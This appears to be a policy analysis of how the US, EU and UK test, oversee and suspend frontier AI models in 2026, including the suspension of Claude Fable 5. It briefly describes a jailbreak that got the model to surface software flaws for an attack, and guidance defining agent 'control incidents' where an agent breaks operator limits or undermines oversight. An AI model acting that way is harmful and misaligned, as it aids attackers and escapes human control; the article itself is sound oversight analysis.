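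The public therefore learns about participation mainly from those who choose to discuss it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If a developer refused to take part and stayed silent, outsiders could not tell whether it had refused or passed.

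CAISI's results became harder to find at about the same time. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable but asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

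His argument was mostly about competition. He wrote that public findings help American researchers build better tests, and that CAISI, in its reports on Chinese models, had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's products. He did not argue that the public needs the results to judge whether American models are safe.

Despite the halt, CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. If the government now publishes results mainly for foreign models, readers will learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models but little about the American models that most of them use.

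### Does secrecy make the tests better or worse?

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of the next model's training data and the details of a successful attack away from criminals. It also lets testers use what the NSA knows about hostile states' methods.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot take mistakes in the test into account, as they could after AISI disclosed the router fault in Zero Energy. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault, a model might cross the threshold because of it, and only the people who built the test could notice.

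*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. The comparison is fair as a complaint about accountability, but AI test results can be misused in a way crash-test data can't, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help somebody do the same.

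A government can publish much about its tests without revealing how to carry out an attack. AISI keeps its questions private but reports scores, numbers of attempts, token limits and known faults. The US government could likewise publish its framework, and could at least name the models it has reviewed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework's release. Tim Harper, who works at the group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The case for release is strong because the framework contains the rules of the process, which are much less sensitive than the test tasks.

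Governments can disclose results only in part. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems. They judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged faster upgrades, without giving a timetable or technical requirements. Withholding the names probably denied attackers a useful hint, but a bank's engineers could not tell from the statement whether their own systems were at risk.

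### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case so far of a government stopping public access to a frontier model. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with some safeguards removed to a smaller group of customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
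|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 worldwide |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 to return for selected government organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls after Anthropic adds safeguards |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores customers' access to Fable 5 |

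The Commerce Department issued the directive because researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. It acted under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

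The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers rather than try to sort them by nationality. It received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script checking the model every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). A government can therefore get a model offline in less than five hours if the developer runs it on its own computers and cooperates. It could not have done this with a model whose weights anyone could download.

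Anthropic disputed the reason. According to its statement, the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood the problem to be a narrow jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

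Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a tester could check the claim by giving the same software to several models and comparing the results. If Anthropic was right, the suspension removed little danger, because an attacker could switch to another model. If it was wrong, Fable 5 had gone on sale with a serious weakness. The government has published no evidence that would settle the question.

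The terms of Fable 5's return are also puzzling, because Anthropic's new safeguards block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had said could find the same flaw and write an attack for it. If so, the safeguards did nothing to prevent the attack that had started the dispute, though they may have kept people from using Fable 5's greater skill on harder attacks. Some customers complained that the returning model refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their programming work.

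The directive was also poorly suited to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, so even if Anthropic had been able to restrict access by nationality, many potential attackers would still have had access. No law gave the Commerce Department direct power to suspend an unsafe model, so it probably used export controls because they were available and quick.

The government acted almost entirely outside its testing process. The agencies had not yet built the new framework, and the published accounts do not mention a CAISI test as the basis for the decision. The government also had a voluntary agreement with Anthropic that provided for testing before and after release. However, a quick suspension is the right response to a truly dangerous weakness, since waiting weeks for a full evaluation could be reckless. This argument would justify a short emergency pause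 followed by a test and a written explanation, but outsiders saw no such explanation.

The case also puts pressure on developers to give the government access that is officially voluntary. A developer that has watched a rival lose its best model for 18 days may share its next one with the government to avoid the same treatment. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July after a "government-mandated preview", although the June order makes access voluntary. Developers could also become less open if they fear that an unfavourable test result might lead to a suspension. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the suspension affects companies' compliance with the order.

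### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has the most complete powers over released models. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission acts in stages, mainly through its AI Office. It can demand documents first and then evaluate the model if it needs to. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Office an alert. The Office may then open what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The developer can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

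The Commission can also request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request under the Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have clearer grounds than the directive against Fable 5, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. They are also likely to be slower. A process of document review, evaluation and dialogue suits a developer whose safety work is inadequate overall, but an attacker could exploit a new weakness many times before the Office finished.

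Before a release, the Commission's power matters mainly because companies know that officials could inspect their work later. Whether this makes companies more careful depends on how likely they think an inspection is and how the possible fine compares with the profit from launching early.

### Britain's debate over compulsory testing

British ministers accept that the government needs its own testers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the country cannot rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced work on the government's cyber defences, a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and a look at how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. None of these would require developers to submit models for testing.

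The government has also put more money into the voluntary system, giving AISI an additional £120 million in its October budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money can pay for more staff and harder tests, but AISI still depends on developers to share their models.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop an unsafe release. They proposed a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a new regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and tests, delay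 or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

The committee heard developers promise not to release unsafe models. It also heard that each company sets its own safety thresholds and judges whether it has met them, so each company decides whether it has kept its promise.

The main argument for the voluntary system is that it works quickly and gives testers unusually good access. A company might not offer a body that could block its product the kind of help that OpenAI gave AISI's safeguard testers. The committee's plan partly addresses this by keeping the regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. But if AISI's evidence could lead to a ban, developers might become guarded with AISI anyway.

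A voluntary system is weakest with the developers that most need checking. The developers that cooperate tend to already spend heavily on safety, while a careless or rushed developer can refuse. A legal right of access would close this gap, even if AISI kept working informally with everyone else, and it would be less disruptive than a power to ban. If the developer released the model anyway, the information would still be useful because the NCSC could start warning British organisations before the release.

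A British ban would have a narrower effect. It would protect people in Britain from some harms, such as an unreliable agent in a hospital. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, so foreign hackers could still use a banned model against Britain, while British defenders might have to do without it. Powers over training and testing would likewise cover only work done in Britain. The committee still has good reason to want them, because AI agents attacked real systems during tests in July, and a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent that.

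On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement called the "Manchester Compact". One of the four aims listed by 10 Downing Street is to let independent experts check how developers manage the risks. In Britain, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so developers can still decline.

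### The American review

The US government is reconsidering its approach. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Counting from the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February 2027. The White House can extend the group's work or hand it to an agency.

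According to the Wall Street Journal, the group's charter treats the AI industry as the main manager of the risks. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* adds that the group will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under "existing authorities". Clayton argued that not being first is very risky, because a country that leads in AI is better placed to deal with its dangers. This is a reason to keep developing models, but it doesn't show that the country would lose its lead by testing them, which would take at most 30 days under the June order.

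The review covers a wider range of harms than the June order, including biological threats and risks to water, energy and transport. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will also consider standards for advanced models, the possible effects of excessive regulation, and whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said the plan lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and her Democratic colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections.

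A reporting duty would need a definition of what to report, and the government already has one. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that breaks the operator's limits on the task or undermines human oversight. The guidance defines near-misses separately. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the event does not count as a control incident, so a law based on this wording would need another clause to cover hijacked agents.

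In the meantime, the administration is relying on the White House Accord that six companies signed in September. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as a change of direction, from the government scrutiny planned in June to the "self-policing" that Trump endorsed in September. But the June order remains in place, so companies now face two voluntary systems, one in which the government examines a model and one in which they hire their own auditors.

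On 3 December, officials met the six companies and set dates for the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. A company can dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes. If the Super Intelligence Force wants an auditor that a company cannot dismiss, it will probably have to ask Congress for additional authority.
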